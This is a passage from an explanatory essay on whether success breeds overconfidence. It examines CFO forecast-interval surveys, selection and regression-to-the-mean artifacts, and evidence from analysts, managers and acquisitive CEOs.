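| Forecaster and market volatility | +1.8 | −3.0 | 4.8 |

The executives who missed started with intervals averaging 12.3 points wide. They widened these by 2.0 points, or about 16%, to about 14 points, but they needed about 41.

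An unbiased forecaster giving 80% intervals would widen them after a miss about four times as much as narrow them after a hit. In the baseline analysis, the CFOs narrowed their intervals after hits 2.8 times as much as they widened them after misses. There are several reasons to doubt this apparently strong evidence that they learned too much from success and too little from failure.

The regression estimates the 7.5-point gap much more directly than the two changes that make it up. It compares executives who had hit with executives who had missed, all answering the same survey, so anything they all did that quarter goes into the survey effect. To split the gap into +2.0 and −5.6, the researchers added back the average effects, and the result depends on how they calculated those averages. About 70% of the executives missed, so the first row of the table implies that the average interval grew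 by 0.3 points over a year. The baseline row implies that it shrank by 0.3 points, although both rows describe the same intervals. A split consistent with the first row would be roughly +2.6 and −5.0.

Arithmetic also helps explain the ratio. As with the German forecasters, widenings and narrowings must roughly cancel over the years. In a group that misses 70% of the time, the average narrowing after a hit must therefore be about 2.3 times the average widening after a miss, however people learn. Most of the apparent preference for success reflects how often the executives missed.

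The executives who hit also had wider intervals to begin with, and unusually wide intervals tend to shrink anyway. When Boutros and colleagues adjusted for how far each person's earlier interval was from the average width, executives who had missed gave next intervals only 1.2 points wider than executives who had hit. The researchers note that such a gap does not by itself show that anyone widened an interval, since both groups could have narrowed theirs by different amounts.

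### Returns above and below the interval

An executive can miss because the market did better than the top of her range or worse than the bottom. The average changes in width after these two kinds of miss depend heavily on what the researchers allowed for:

| Effects allowed for | Return above the interval | Return below the interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4 | +4.1 |
| Forecaster and survey | +3.0 | −0.2 |
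| Forecaster and market volatility | +1.1 | +3.5 |

Executives responded mainly to bad surprises in the regression without survey effects, but only to good ones once survey effects were added (the −0.2 for bad surprises is not distinguishable from zero). This is probably because large losses come in turbulent markets, when most executives miss on the same side and most widen their intervals. Survey effects remove the changes executives made in common. Some of those changes were a response to turbulence, but some may have been a response to having been wrong, and the regression cannot separate the two.

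Turbulence alone widens executives' intervals. Ben-David and colleagues found that the average interval was 2.2 percentage points wider when the VIX, a measure of expected volatility taken from option prices, was one standard deviation higher. Executives widened their intervals by about as much after a miss. The extra width in turbulent markets was far too small, since the hit rate was 23% in the more volatile half of the quarters and 51% in the calmer half.

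The executives' adjustments also depended on the direction of their mistake. In the baseline version, those surprised by a high return lengthened the upper part of their interval, from their best guess to the top, by 38%, and the lower part by only 13%. Those surprised by a low return shortened the upper part by 30% and lengthened the lower part by 19%, though the 19% estimate is imprecise. Boutros and colleagues conclude that executives know which way they were wrong. That is plausible, but chance could also explain some of the pattern. Executives are more likely to be surprised by a high return when the upper part of their interval is short, and short parts tend to lengthen by chance in the next forecast.

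### Who learned least

Only about half of the executives who missed widened their next interval. Those who did had a hit rate of 29% with the new interval, compared with 19% for the others. One executive, labeled Forecaster 126, was surprised by high returns in five surveys between 2012 and 2013. After each miss, this person raised the bottom of the interval but barely moved the top, so the interval became narrower.

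Boutros and colleagues grouped executives by the average width of their first four forecast intervals. After later misses, the executives with the narrowest intervals changed them least.

| Average width of first four intervals | Widening after a later miss (points) | Percentage increase |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 points | 0.3 | 3% |
| 10 to 20 points | 1.5 | 8% |
| More than 20 points | 7.4 | 24% |

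Executives also widened their intervals less after a miss as they gained practice. Those who missed with their first forecast widened the next interval by about 3.0 points, but by the ninth response the widening had disappeared. (The paper's introduction describes this as the ninth miss, but the regression counts responses.) Four executives answered more than 40 times. Of these, the one who ended with the widest intervals began with an interval of 5 points. This executive's average interval rose to 13 points over the next 17 forecasts and was still about 13 after 44 forecasts.

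### A belief held too firmly

Boutros and colleagues explain these results without self-attribution bias. In their model, executives learn about the variance of returns by the rules of probability, but they start with too low an estimate and hold it too firmly. The formula given earlier for a Bayesian's new variance can be rewritten to show how much a single return changes the estimate:

change in variance = (error² − old variance) / (*n* + 1)

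Here *n* is again the number of past observations that a belief is equivalent to. Suppose an executive's interval is 12.3 points wide, the average among those who missed, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Her best guess is wrong by 20 points, roughly a typical error for a miss. If *n* is 10, she should widen her interval by about 8 points. For her to widen it by only 2 points, *n* would have to be about 49, as if her belief rested on 49 years of returns.

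A belief firm enough to explain why executives widen their intervals so little after a miss can't also explain why they narrow them so much after a hit. The average interval that contained the return was 20.7 points wide. If *n* is 49, an executive with that interval should narrow it by at most 0.2 points, even if her best guess was exactly right. The CFOs narrowed theirs by 5.6 points in the baseline and 2.7 in the simple averages. To get those figures from the formula, *n* would have to be no more than about 1 for the first and 3 for the second. These are rough calculations from averages, but the mismatch is too large for rounding to explain.

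The CFOs' response faded until it disappeared, which is also hard to reconcile with the model. As the authors point out, each new result makes a belief firmer. But if a belief already has the weight of 49 observations, eight more should weaken the response to a given error by only about 14%.

The formula also doesn't explain why people with the narrowest intervals learned least. A low estimate of the variance should speed up learning, because it makes a given error more surprising. Suppose two executives both have an *n* of 10 and both make an error of 20 points, but one believes the standard deviation is 5 points and the other believes it is 15. The first should widen her interval by 54% and the second by 3.5%.

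The paper gets the opposite result by arguing that people who underestimate the variance must also be more certain of their estimate. The argument starts from the standard statistical result that the variance of a sample variance is 2σ⁴/(*N* − 1), where σ is the standard deviation and *N* the number of observations. A smaller σ reduces this uncertainty in absolute terms, but as a fraction of the estimated variance, the uncertainty depends only on *N*. The model therefore needs a separate assumption that executives with narrow intervals hold their beliefs more firmly, and the survey does not directly measure how firmly they hold them.

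Boutros and colleagues also compared people who hit one year and missed the next with people who missed and then hit. In the baseline version, the first group's intervals ended 2.8 points narrower than they started, and the second group's ended 2.4 points wider. They attribute this to beliefs becoming firmer after each result, so that the earlier result counts for more. But under their formula, the new variance after two results is (*n* × old variance + first error² + second error²) / (*n* + 2), which is the same whichever error comes first. If executives do give more weight to early results, they resemble Langer and Roth's coin-tossers more than Bayesians. Alternatively, those who hit first may have started with wide intervals and those who missed first with narrow ones.

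The authors acknowledge that their model does not fully solve the puzzle. It implies that executives become well calibrated with enough experience, but those with the longest records did not. The authors also do not claim that CFOs literally use Bayes' rule.

A looser version of the explanation that executives hold a belief too firmly may still be right. An executive who is sure that the market rarely moves by more than 10% may treat a 40% loss as a freak event that teaches her nothing about ordinary years. She would then stay overprecise even if she didn't overrate her own skill. Researchers could test this explanation against self-attribution bias by asking people how sure they are of the range they give. A firm belief should weaken the response to both hits and misses, while self-attribution bias should weaken only the response to misses.

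### How two versions of the study gave opposite impressions

Boutros, Graham and Harvey dealt more openly with overconfidence in an earlier version of the study, *Managerial Recalibration* (2018). They wrote that a lucky hit "fuels additional overconfidence" because it leads executives to tighten forecast intervals that were already too narrow. But they added that the widening after a miss was "much greater than the narrowing after hitting the interval". This suggests that CFOs learn more from failure than from success, the opposite of what self-attribution bias predicts.

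The results in the same draft do not support that statement. Across 4,249 pairs of forecasts, executives on average narrowed their intervals by 2.8 points after a hit and widened them by 1.7 after a miss. The statement may refer to misses below the interval, after which executives widened their intervals by 4.2 points, or to total widening, which exceeded total narrowing because misses were more than twice as common as hits.

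The simple averages barely changed between the two versions; in 2020 they were −2.7 and +1.6. But the 2020 version put more emphasis on a regression with forecaster and survey effects, which roughly doubled the estimated narrowing after a hit. A reader of the 2020 baseline could therefore conclude that CFOs learn nearly three times as much from success as from failure, although the underlying data had hardly changed.

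The 2020 paper instead describes both narrowing intervals after a hit and widening them after a miss as learning. Its closing discussion also overstates the response to failure by saying that executives who miss update by about 7.5 points. That figure is the gap between executives who hit and those who missed. Those who missed widened their intervals by only 2.0 points.

The study has been revised further but has not yet appeared in a journal. In a CV from November 2023, Boutros (2023) dates the latest draft to October of that year and lists it as "revise and resubmit" at *The Review of Financial Studies*, meaning the editors had asked for changes before deciding whether to publish it. The abstract is the same as in 2020. Harvey still lists the study as a working paper in *Campbell R. Harvey's New Research*, which includes articles published in 2026.

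### Could self-attribution bias be at work?

The Duke researchers never asked executives why a forecast had turned out right or wrong, so they know the outcomes and the later intervals but not the explanations that, in the economists' theory, connect them. Executives who took too much credit for hits and made excuses for misses would narrow their intervals too much after a hit and widen them too little after a miss. The CFOs' answers show this pattern, but they would also show it if people's intervals merely fluctuated around a width that was too narrow.

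It is also unclear whether executives saw a hit as a success or a miss as a failure. The stock-market question is a minor part of the survey, and they would have to remember or look up their range from a year earlier to know whether it had contained the return. An executive who expected 5% and saw the market rise by 25% made a large error, but may have been too pleased to think of it as a failure.

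After a hit, executives lowered the top of their range by 2.8 points on average and left the bottom where it was, according to the 2018 draft. This is some evidence that they had not become more confident in their own accuracy, since a more confident forecaster would be expected to pull in both ends. Lowering only the top looks more like they had become less hopeful that the market would do very well.

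A comparison with Japan also counts against self-attribution bias as the main cause of narrow intervals. Ben-David and colleagues describe a replication by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki, in which Japanese chief executives' 80% intervals for their own stock market contained the actual return 36.3% of the time, the same as the American figure. Yet psychologists have found much less self-attribution bias in Japan than in the United States. If the bias were the main cause, Japanese executives should have been better calibrated. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two stock markets behaved differently and nobody measured how either group of executives explained their results.

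## Can selection make success and failure look unequal when they are not?

The American finance chiefs narrowed their intervals by 5.6 points after a hit and widened them by only 2.0 after a miss. Forecasters who learned nothing from the outcomes could produce almost the same figures, because wider intervals tend to hit more often. This is an example of selection, meaning that the people or cases researchers see after success differ from those they see after failure for reasons other than the outcome's effect. Depending on how it works, selection can create the appearance of self-attribution bias or hide it.

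### Wide intervals hit more often

In a hypothetical example, forecasters state an interval either 10 or 30 points wide, choosing the width at random each time and ignoring their past results. The narrow interval contains the outcome 15% of the time and the wide one 45%. The table tracks 200 of their forecasts, 100 of each width.

| | Intervals 10 wide | Intervals 30 wide | Average width | Average width next time | Change |
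|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 15 | 45 | 25.0 | 20.0 | −5.0 |
| Misses | 85 | 55 | 17.9 | 20.0 | +2.1 |

These forecasters seem to respond more than twice as strongly to success as to failure, although they respond to neither. The cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by ones nearer the average by chance alone. Three-quarters of the hits came from wide intervals, so the interval after a hit was usually narrower.

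The finance chiefs' intervals differed in the same way. Boutros and colleagues report that intervals that contained the return averaged 20.7 points wide, while those that missed it averaged 11.7. Some of that difference would remain at the next forecast. If one executive always states an interval of 30 points and another always states 10, the first will hit more often, but neither will change their width afterward. Only the temporary part of the difference creates the false appearance of a response to hitting or missing.

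The direction of the error depends on the hit rate, because the rarer outcome always seems to have the larger effect. When most forecasts miss, as the finance chiefs' did, random fluctuation looks like self-attribution bias. Suppose instead that forecasters who learn nothing from their results hit 70% of the time with the narrow interval and 90% of the time with the wide one. Their average width then falls by 1.25 points after a hit and rises by 5 after a miss, which is the four-to-one ratio expected of an unbiased forecaster who does learn and states 80% intervals.

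This kind of fluctuation could also explain the gap of 0.09 that remained in the German survey. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve and her usual interval contains the outcome half the time. If her width is at random either 23% above or 23% below its usual level, her wide intervals will hit 59% of the time and her narrow ones 40%. On average, her relative width will fall by 0.046 after a hit and rise by 0.045 after a miss. The 2005 draft of *The Dynamics of Overconfidence* reports a fall of 0.044 and a rise of 0.046. The value of 23% happens to fit, but it is not implausibly large. The forecasters' actual month-to-month changes were about twice as large as it implies, although a few extreme answers may account for much of that.

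The same draft has direct evidence that the forecasters who were right differed from those who were wrong. In 23 of 24 months, those who had just been right also had the better record over all earlier months, by 9.6 percentage points on average. They may have been more skilled, or they may have usually stated wider intervals.

### Why forecaster effects do not help

Forecaster effects remove only each person's average change in width. In the first example that average is zero for everyone, so the effects remove nothing. Each person's width still fluctuates, and their hits still tend to come when it is large.

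Forecaster effects can even increase the error when each person has made only a few forecasts. Suppose everyone in the example makes three forecasts, which gives two changes per person. Forecaster effects compare each person with herself, so only people with one hit and one miss contribute to the comparison.

| First two results | Average widths of the three forecasts | Change after the hit | Change after the miss |
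|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, then miss | 25.0, 17.9, 20.0 | −7.1 | +2.1 |
| Miss, then hit | 17.9, 25.0, 20.0 | −5.0 | +7.1 |

The gap between the two kinds of change now averages 10.7 points. Without forecaster effects it was 7.1.

Survey effects can produce a similar result. Nearly everyone misses in a turbulent quarter, so a comparison within quarters depends mostly on calm quarters, when the width of an interval matters more to whether it hits. If the forecasters in the example all miss in half the quarters, and in the other half hit with 30% of their narrow intervals and 90% of their wide ones, the gap within a quarter is 12.5 points.

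The finance chiefs' gap grew in the same way when Boutros and colleagues added forecaster effects, and again when they added survey effects. Regression to the mean alone would make the gap grow, and real differences between people and between quarters could also have caused this. The growth is therefore not necessarily a sign that better controls uncovered a stronger response.

### People who drop out

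Researchers can measure a change in confidence only in people who are still there to answer. Suppose 100 traders have a losing year. Half lower their confidence by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the other half do not lower it. Traders who lose confidence are more likely to quit.

| Fall in confidence | Traders | Share who stay | Number who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | 40% | 20 |
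| None | 50 | 90% | 45 |

The average fall in confidence is 10 points across all the traders who lost, but only about 6 among the 65 who stay, because most of those who lowered their confidence after their losses have left. If 100 successful traders raise their confidence by 10 points and all stay, a researcher will find a rise of 10 and a fall of 6, and may conclude that traders learn more from success than from failure.

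This error arises because the people who leave after failure have changed their minds by a different amount from the people who stay. A high dropout rate does not cause it by itself. If 65% of each half had stayed, the average fall among those who stayed would still have been 10 points.

Selection can also have the opposite effect. Traders who shrug off their losses may keep taking large risks until they run out of money, while those chastened by losses trade cautiously and survive. Swapping the two shares in the table makes the average fall among those who stay nearly 14 points, which could conceal a real bias towards success.

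For 10,157 of the 14,800 finance chiefs' forecasts, Boutros and colleagues had no forecast from the same person exactly a year later. There is little sign that failure drove people away, since a follow-up exists for 30% of the forecasts that hit and 32% of those that missed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the people who stayed after a miss could still differ from those who stayed after a hit. Some executives could have stopped answering because a miss embarrassed them, while others who had missed became keener to try again. The problem may be worse in studies of careers, because giving up trading is much more drastic than skipping a survey.

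A group's average confidence can rise even if no member becomes more confident, because less confident people may leave sooner. Suppose that half of a group of new traders rate their ability at 60 out of 100 and half at 80, and that these ratings never change. If 20% of those who chose 60 and 5% of those who chose 80 leave each year, the average rating rises from 70 to 77 after ten years. A researcher who compared newcomers with veterans might wrongly conclude that experience had made the veterans more confident. Studies of chief executives who buy one company after another face the same problem, since an executive whose first purchase shook her confidence may never make a second.

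*The Dynamics of Overconfidence* argues that poor performers seldom last long in financial markets, so experienced forecasters have probably done well, and self-attribution bias should have made them overconfident. But confident people may also last longer because they are slower to give up. Forecasters with long careers did not state significantly narrower intervals than newcomers, so neither process clearly affected how certain they were.

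### Choosing what looks best

People also choose what to attempt. Van den Steen's model implies that choosing whatever looks most likely to work is enough to make them too optimistic about their choice.

Suppose a trader can use any of several strategies, each with a 50% chance of success. She rates each at 40%, 50% or 60%, with equal probability, so her estimates are right on average. But she uses the strategy she rates highest, so she tends to pick one she has overrated. With two to choose from, she gives her choice a 54% chance on average, and with five, 59%. She overestimates her choice on average without distorting any estimate to please herself.

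This optimism affects how she explains results. Suppose a sound plan succeeds 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time, through luck. The trader who chose a plan thinks it 80% likely to be sound, and an outsider thinks it 50% likely. Both then see the result and use the rules of probability to update their estimates.

| Probability that the plan was sound | Trader who chose it | Outsider |
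|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 80% | 50% |
| After a success | 94% | 80% |
| After a failure | 50% | 20% |

When the plan fails, the trader thinks there is a 50% chance that it was sound and failed because of bad luck. The outsider puts that chance at 20%. When the plan succeeds, the trader is also more inclined than the outsider to credit the plan. To the outsider, she seems to be taking credit for her successes and making excuses for her failures, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

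Her confidence, however, rises by 14 points after a success and falls by 30 after a failure, as it should for someone who expected to succeed. Researchers would therefore find self-attribution bias in her if they only asked people to explain their results, but not if they measured her beliefs against the correct benchmark.

*Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) derives several other familiar errors from the same mechanism. Each member of a group may think she is the best, because each chose the approach that looked best to her. Two partners' estimates of their own contributions may add up to more than 100%, even if neither is trying to look good. The mechanism also slows learning. In the example, one failure would persuade the outsider to abandon the plan, while the trader might reasonably try it again. In the 2004 article, Van den Steen adds that people will overestimate the precision of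 their estimates. A forecaster who picks the method she considers most accurate will probably overrate its accuracy, so her intervals may be too narrow even before she has had any success.

Whether such people are unbiased depends on where their beliefs came from. If the trader knows that her ratings of the five strategies contain random errors, she should realise that the highest rating is probably too high, and lower it. Van den Steen avoids this objection by assuming that people start from different beliefs and do not take disagreement as a sign that they are mistaken. His claim that the overoptimism is rational depends mostly on that assumption.

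*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* calls the failure to make this correction statistical naivety. In four studies, students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose, behaving as if they did not realise that overestimating an option makes them more likely to choose it. This excess optimism was greater when there were more options, when the options were closer in value and when their values were less certain. On this account, people overestimate the option before they choose it, whereas a wish to justify the decision would inflate their opinion of it afterwards. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two explanations by asking people to rate every option before they choose.

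### Who becomes a trader

Gervais and Odean concede that people who are confident of their ability are more likely to choose to trade. Traders in financial markets may therefore have had some of their overconfidence before they started trading.

Suppose that ability follows a bell curve, and that each person's opinion of her own ability is right on average but contains an error that varies as much as ability itself does. If the 10% of people with the highest opinions of themselves become traders, they will be 1.24 standard deviations better than the average person, but will believe they are 2.48 standard deviations better. They are right to think they have talent, but they believe they have twice as much as they do, even though the population they came from was not overconfident on average. As with the choice of strategy, they could avoid the error by allowing for the uncertainty in their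 own opinions, which in this example would mean halving their estimates of how far above average they are.

Researchers who found that these traders were overconfident, and knew that most had had some success, might conclude that success caused the overconfidence unless they had also measured confidence at the start of the traders' careers. This kind of entry can also hide self-attribution bias. The traders should lose confidence as results come in, but that loss may be offset by the confidence they gain from giving their successes too much weight.

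### A false benefit of overconfidence in children

In a 2007 study, overconfidence appeared to help children. They predicted how many words they would remember from a list, studied it, recalled what they could, and then did the same with more lists. The highly overconfident children improved more, or declined less, than the others. The researchers suggested that confidence had kept these children trying.

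Almost two decades later, Hu, Zhao and colleagues repeated the study with 30 children aged six to eight and found the same pattern (*Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children’s Learning?*, 2026). But the highly overconfident children had started with lower scores, and by the end the two groups recalled about the same number of words.

The problem was the measure of overconfidence, which was the child's prediction minus her score. Suppose every child predicts 8 words and can remember 5 on average, but on the first list half of them happen to remember 4 and half 6. The first half overestimated by 4 words and the second half by only 2, so the researchers put the first half in the highly overconfident group. On the next list both halves average 5. The "highly overconfident" children gained a word and the others lost one, though their confidence was identical. An unlucky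 first score puts a child in the overconfident group and also gives her a low starting point to improve from, just as a wide interval makes a hit more likely and leaves more room to narrow.

The team then simulated 1,000 children in each of four computer models, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*. In one model, overconfidence had no effect on learning, but the 2007 method still showed a benefit.

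Finally, the researchers fitted 64 children with a device that supposedly measured memory from brain activity, and told a random half that their memory was excellent and the other half that it was poor. This changed the children's confidence, but recall changed by about the same amount in both groups. When the researchers sorted the same children by the 2007 method, the apparent benefit came back.

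A sample of 64 is too small to exclude a modest benefit, and a few minutes of false praise may not have the same effect as a lasting belief. The study also tested how confidence affects performance, not how success affects confidence. It is still relevant here because the false pattern replicated. Repeating a flawed comparison with new people can reproduce the flaw, so the agreement between the German and American surveys, which both found narrowing after hits and widening after misses, is weaker support than it seems.

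### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way to correct for regression to the mean is to compare intervals that started equally wide. In the first example, people with 10-point intervals widen them by 10 points on average whether they hit or miss, and people with 30-point intervals narrow them by 10 either way, so the false gap disappears. The finance chiefs' gap of 7.5 points comes from a regression that doesn't adjust for starting width, so fluctuation may account for part of it.

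Any gap that remains after this adjustment could still partly reflect things other than learning. If two executives answer the same survey with intervals of the same width, one can hit and the other miss only because one interval is higher than the other. After a strong year for the market, the executives who hit will mostly be those who were more optimistic, and optimists may revise their forecasts differently for reasons other than learning. Some of those who hit will also be more skilled, and so justified in narrowing their intervals.

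Dropouts are harder to deal with. Researchers can try to contact the people who left, but those who quit a career in disgust may not want to talk about it. Researchers can also give more weight to stayers who resemble the leavers. This works if they know beforehand what makes people leave, such as age or the size of their losses. In the example of the 100 losing traders, people left because their confidence had fallen, and researchers can't observe that fall in anyone who has left.

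Researchers can at least work out how much the missing people could change the average. The 65 traders who stayed lowered their confidence by 400 points in total. If none of the 35 who left had lowered theirs, the average fall for all 100 would be 4 points, and if each of the 35 had lowered theirs by 20, it would be 11. A researcher who found an average rise of 10 points after success could not say whether confidence changed more after success or after failure.

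Random feedback solves more of these problems than any adjustment can. If researchers decide by lottery who succeeds and who fails, the two groups will start with the same confidence, skill and taste for risk on average. But participants can still leave after bad news, and the people who volunteer may be unusual.

Random feedback also makes it fair to compare the two groups with each other, but the change in each group's confidence over time can still have other causes. Suppose that success raises confidence by 5 points and failure lowers it by 5, but that everyone also loses 2 points during the session because the task is harder than it looked. The researchers will measure a rise of 3 and a fall of 7, and may think that people learn more from failure. They could detect the general decline by including a third group that receives no feedback.

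Randomly assigning outcomes in an experiment can show how people respond to success and failure. But because participants do the task they are given, even a perfect experiment of this kind cannot show how much of traders' overconfidence came from choosing their profession, their strategies and when to stop.

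## What do the records of analysts, managers and investors show?

Some of the most cited evidence for self-attribution bias comes from records of earnings forecasts by analysts and company managers, acquisitions by chief executives, and trades by investors. These decisions are more realistic than laboratory tasks because careers and large sums of money depend on them. But the records seldom show what people believed, so researchers usually have to infer overconfidence from what people did.

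### Analysts after a good year

Stock analysts forecast how much each company they follow will earn per share in the coming quarter. Hilary and Menzly (2006), in *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, found that analysts who had been more accurate than the median analyst over the previous four quarters were less accurate in their next forecast, which was also further from the median forecast of all analysts following the company. They attribute both changes to self-attribution bias, arguing that analysts who take too much credit for a good year then rely too much on their own research and too little on public information.

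They used forecasts from 1980 to 1997 and counted a forecast as a success if its error was smaller than the median error for the same company and quarter. They measured recent success both by the number of successes in the last four quarters and by the length of the current run. They compared each analyst's forecasts for the same company at different times, so lasting differences in skill cannot explain the result. *Are Analysts Still Overconfident?* (2014), a University of Warwick student paper modelled on their study, describes the controls, which include the median error for that company and quarter, the time left until the quarter ends, the company's size and whether it made a loss.

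The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence of overconfidence than the distance from the consensus. Suppose an analyst's own estimate and the consensus each have a typical error of 10 cents, and the two errors are unrelated. Her best forecast lies halfway between them and has a typical error of 7.1 cents. If a good year leads her to put 70% of the weight on her own estimate, her forecast moves 40% further from the consensus and its typical error rises to 7.6 cents. If she had instead learned that her research was better than she had thought, she would also have moved away from the consensus, but her forecasts would have become more accurate.

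In *Analysts’ Overconfidence and the Usefulness of Their Information to Firm Managers*, Yuan Li repeated the test with 28,305 yearly observations from 1985 to 2018. The table gives the results as percentages of the average distance and the average error, on the assumption that the regressions use the same units as the paper's summary statistics.

| | Distance from the consensus | Forecast error |
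|---|---|---|
| Each extra success in the last four quarters | +5% | +3% |
| Each extra success in the current run | +2% | −1% (not distinguishable from zero) |

These effects are small. For a $50 share, the average error was about 15 cents, and each extra success added about half a cent. An analyst's error would be about 2 cents larger after four recent successes than after none.

### Why success may seem to do harm

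Comparing analysts with their own averages removes differences in skill, but it makes them seem to get worse after success and better after failure even when their results are random. Suppose an analyst beats the median in 10 of 20 quarters purely by luck. If she has had four successes in a row, only 6 successes remain among her other 16 quarters, so her next forecast has a 37.5% chance of being a success. After four failures in a row, the chance is 62.5%. Adjusting for her accuracy over the whole period causes the same distortion, which is greater when records are short.

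This could explain much of the loss of accuracy in Li's replication. Li used one observation a year for each analyst and company, so a lucky forecast counts as a small error one year and usually as a success in the next year's record. With two years of data, chance alone would produce the whole 3% increase if unsuccessful earnings forecasts for a $50 share missed by about 4 cents more than successful ones. With four years of data, the difference would have to be about 8 cents.

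The same distortion would help explain why a longer run of successes did not reduce accuracy. Last year's lucky forecast is usually one of the oldest in the four quarters, so it lengthens the current run only if the later forecasts succeeded too. The greater distance from the consensus is harder to explain this way, because a successful forecast need not have been close to the consensus. Hilary and Menzly report that their results held under different estimation techniques. Even so, any such test depends on estimating how accurate an analyst would have been without her recent success, which is hard to do from a short record.

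Neither measure of success tests whether analysts respond unequally to success and failure. When researchers count successes from zero to four, they assume that one fewer success changes an analyst's behaviour as much as one more. An analyst who overreacts equally to good and bad results could therefore produce the same pattern. Her confidence would rise too far after a good year and fall too far after a bad one, but it would not grow over her career.

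### A reason to stand out

Analysts may also exaggerate their views deliberately. A bold forecast attracts attention, makes an analyst look well informed and can bring her employer trading commissions. An analyst with a good record has more to gain because more investors will act on what she writes.

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, tried to separate this motive from overconfidence, using 1.37 million forecasts by 5,306 analysts. If analysts give their private information the right weight, earnings should be equally likely to fall above or below their forecasts, whichever side of the consensus those forecasts are on. Instead, earnings fell on average about 19% of the way back from the forecast towards the consensus. Analysts moved too far from the consensus mainly when they were more optimistic than it. When they were more pessimistic, they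 tended not to move far enough, as they might if they wanted to stay on good terms with the companies they covered.

Analysts with better records gave too much weight to their own information, as both explanations predict. But among analysts with similar records, the less able ones did this more. Chen and Jiang measured ability by how often an analyst's forecasts moved the consensus towards the earnings the company later reported. They argue that overconfident analysts would not know their own ability, so ability should make no difference once their records are taken into account. They conclude that weaker analysts deliberately take bigger gambles because they have less of a career to protect.

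That conclusion does not quite follow, because analysts with the same record may differ in ability without knowing it. Suppose two such analysts both put 60% of the weight on their own information, when the right weight is 50% for one and 40% for the other. The less able analyst exaggerates more, but neither does so deliberately. Chen and Jiang's other evidence is harder to explain by overconfidence. Analysts overweighted their private information more when they covered heavily traded shares, where commissions are larger, and this effect was stronger for those with good records.

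Li's main finding was that companies' investment followed an analyst's long-term growth forecasts more closely when that analyst had recently been successful. The effect disappeared when Li paired the successful analyst's record with a different analyst's forecast. Li suggests that overconfident analysts reveal more of their own research, which company managers do not already know. If so, a successful analyst's independence may also be useful to managers. Another possible explanation is that managers simply think a successful analyst is skilled. Li controlled for the accuracy of the analyst's next quarterly forecast, but a single forecast is a poor measure of skill.

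### Managers who forecast their own earnings

Company managers also publish earnings forecasts, and Hilary and Hsu (2011), in *Endogenous overconfidence in managerial forecasts*, found a similar pattern among them. Managers who had forecast accurately over the previous four quarters then made less accurate forecasts that differed more from the analysts' consensus. Their forecasts were also more precise, in the sense that a forecast of $1.05 a share is more precise than one of $1.00 to $1.10. This resembles the way overprecise forecasters give narrower intervals. Precision is closer to a measure of confidence than anything in the study of analysts, although a manager may state a narrow range to reassure investors rather than because she believes it.

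The study covers 5,768 forecasts from 1994 to 2007, according to a summary by HKUST, a university in Hong Kong. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's run of accurate forecasts raised her next error by 14% of the median error. Hilary and Hsu claim only that successful managers do worse than their own skill and circumstances would predict, not that they become worse than other managers. As with the analysts, the result therefore depends on how well the researchers can estimate how accurate a manager would otherwise have been.

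Investors and analysts seem to have noticed the problem. When a manager's run of accurate forecasts was one standard deviation longer, the share price response to her forecast was smaller by about 40% of the median response, and analysts' response was smaller by more than 50% of their median. People should normally trust a forecaster more after she has been right several times, so these weaker responses are good evidence that something about the forecasts had changed.

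However, a manager could make a large error after a run of accurate forecasts without having become overconfident. Managers have some discretion over the earnings they report and may use it to meet their forecasts. For example, a manager can bring forward revenue from the next quarter, but this makes the next target harder to reach, and she may eventually miss one by a wide margin.

Hilary and Hsu say that managers' overconfidence comes and goes, because poor results can lower a manager's opinion of her skill again. A series of temporary overreactions fits this description at least as well as the economists' theory, in which overconfidence builds up over a mix of successes and failures.

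### Chief executives who keep buying companies

A chief executive (CEO) who buys another company usually has limited information about its value and may not learn for years whether the purchase was good. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, Billett and Qian (2008) traced the acquisitions of individual American CEOs. They judged each deal by how the buyer's share price moved when it was announced, compared with the movement they would otherwise have expected. The study covered purchases of publicly traded companies between 1980 and 2002, according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*. First deals left the buyer's value roughly unchanged, while later ones lowered it by 1.5% on average.

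CEOs were more likely to make another acquisition if their earlier ones had gone well, but their earlier success did not make the later deals any less harmful. If that success had reflected skill, CEOs with good records should have made better purchases later. Billett and Qian think it was mostly luck, which the CEOs mistook for ability. But Golubov, Yawson and Zhang (2015) found that some companies earn persistently high returns when they announce acquisitions, so a CEO with several good deals behind her may have some reason to be confident.

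Billett and Qian also found that CEOs bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before first ones. These purchases are useful but indirect evidence of what the CEOs believed. A CEO who knew that an acquisition would harm shareholders, but wanted to run a bigger company, would have little reason to buy its shares beforehand. However, a CEO might also have bought shares because she was optimistic about some other part of the business.

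Doukas and Petmezas, in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar decline in Britain in purchases of private companies between 1980 and 2004. They classified managers who made at least five acquisitions within three years as overconfident. Returns were lower on the fifth and later deals than on the first. The managers classified as overconfident also earned less than others when they announced their deals and did poorly in the long run.

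This definition makes overconfidence hard to separate from what it is supposed to explain. A manager may make five acquisitions in three years because she overrates herself, or because she has found five companies worth buying. Doukas and Petmezas tested whether differences between companies that buy often and those that don't could explain the result, and concluded that they could not. In the version published in 2007, they added managers' trades in their own companies' shares as a second measure of overconfidence.

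One rival explanation of the American results is less likely to apply to the British data. Buyers of public companies in the United States often pay with their own shares, and investors may take this as a sign that the buyer's managers think those shares are overpriced. The buyer's share price can then fall even if the acquisition is a good one. In Britain, buyers paid in cash for more than half of the deals that Doukas and Petmezas studied, and in shares for only 5.3%.

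### Why returns could fall without overconfidence

Returns can fall from one acquisition to the next without anyone becoming more confident, because a company that buys its best targets first will have worse ones left. If the available acquisitions would add 3%, 2% and 1% to its value, each deal will return less than the one before, even though every purchase is sensible.

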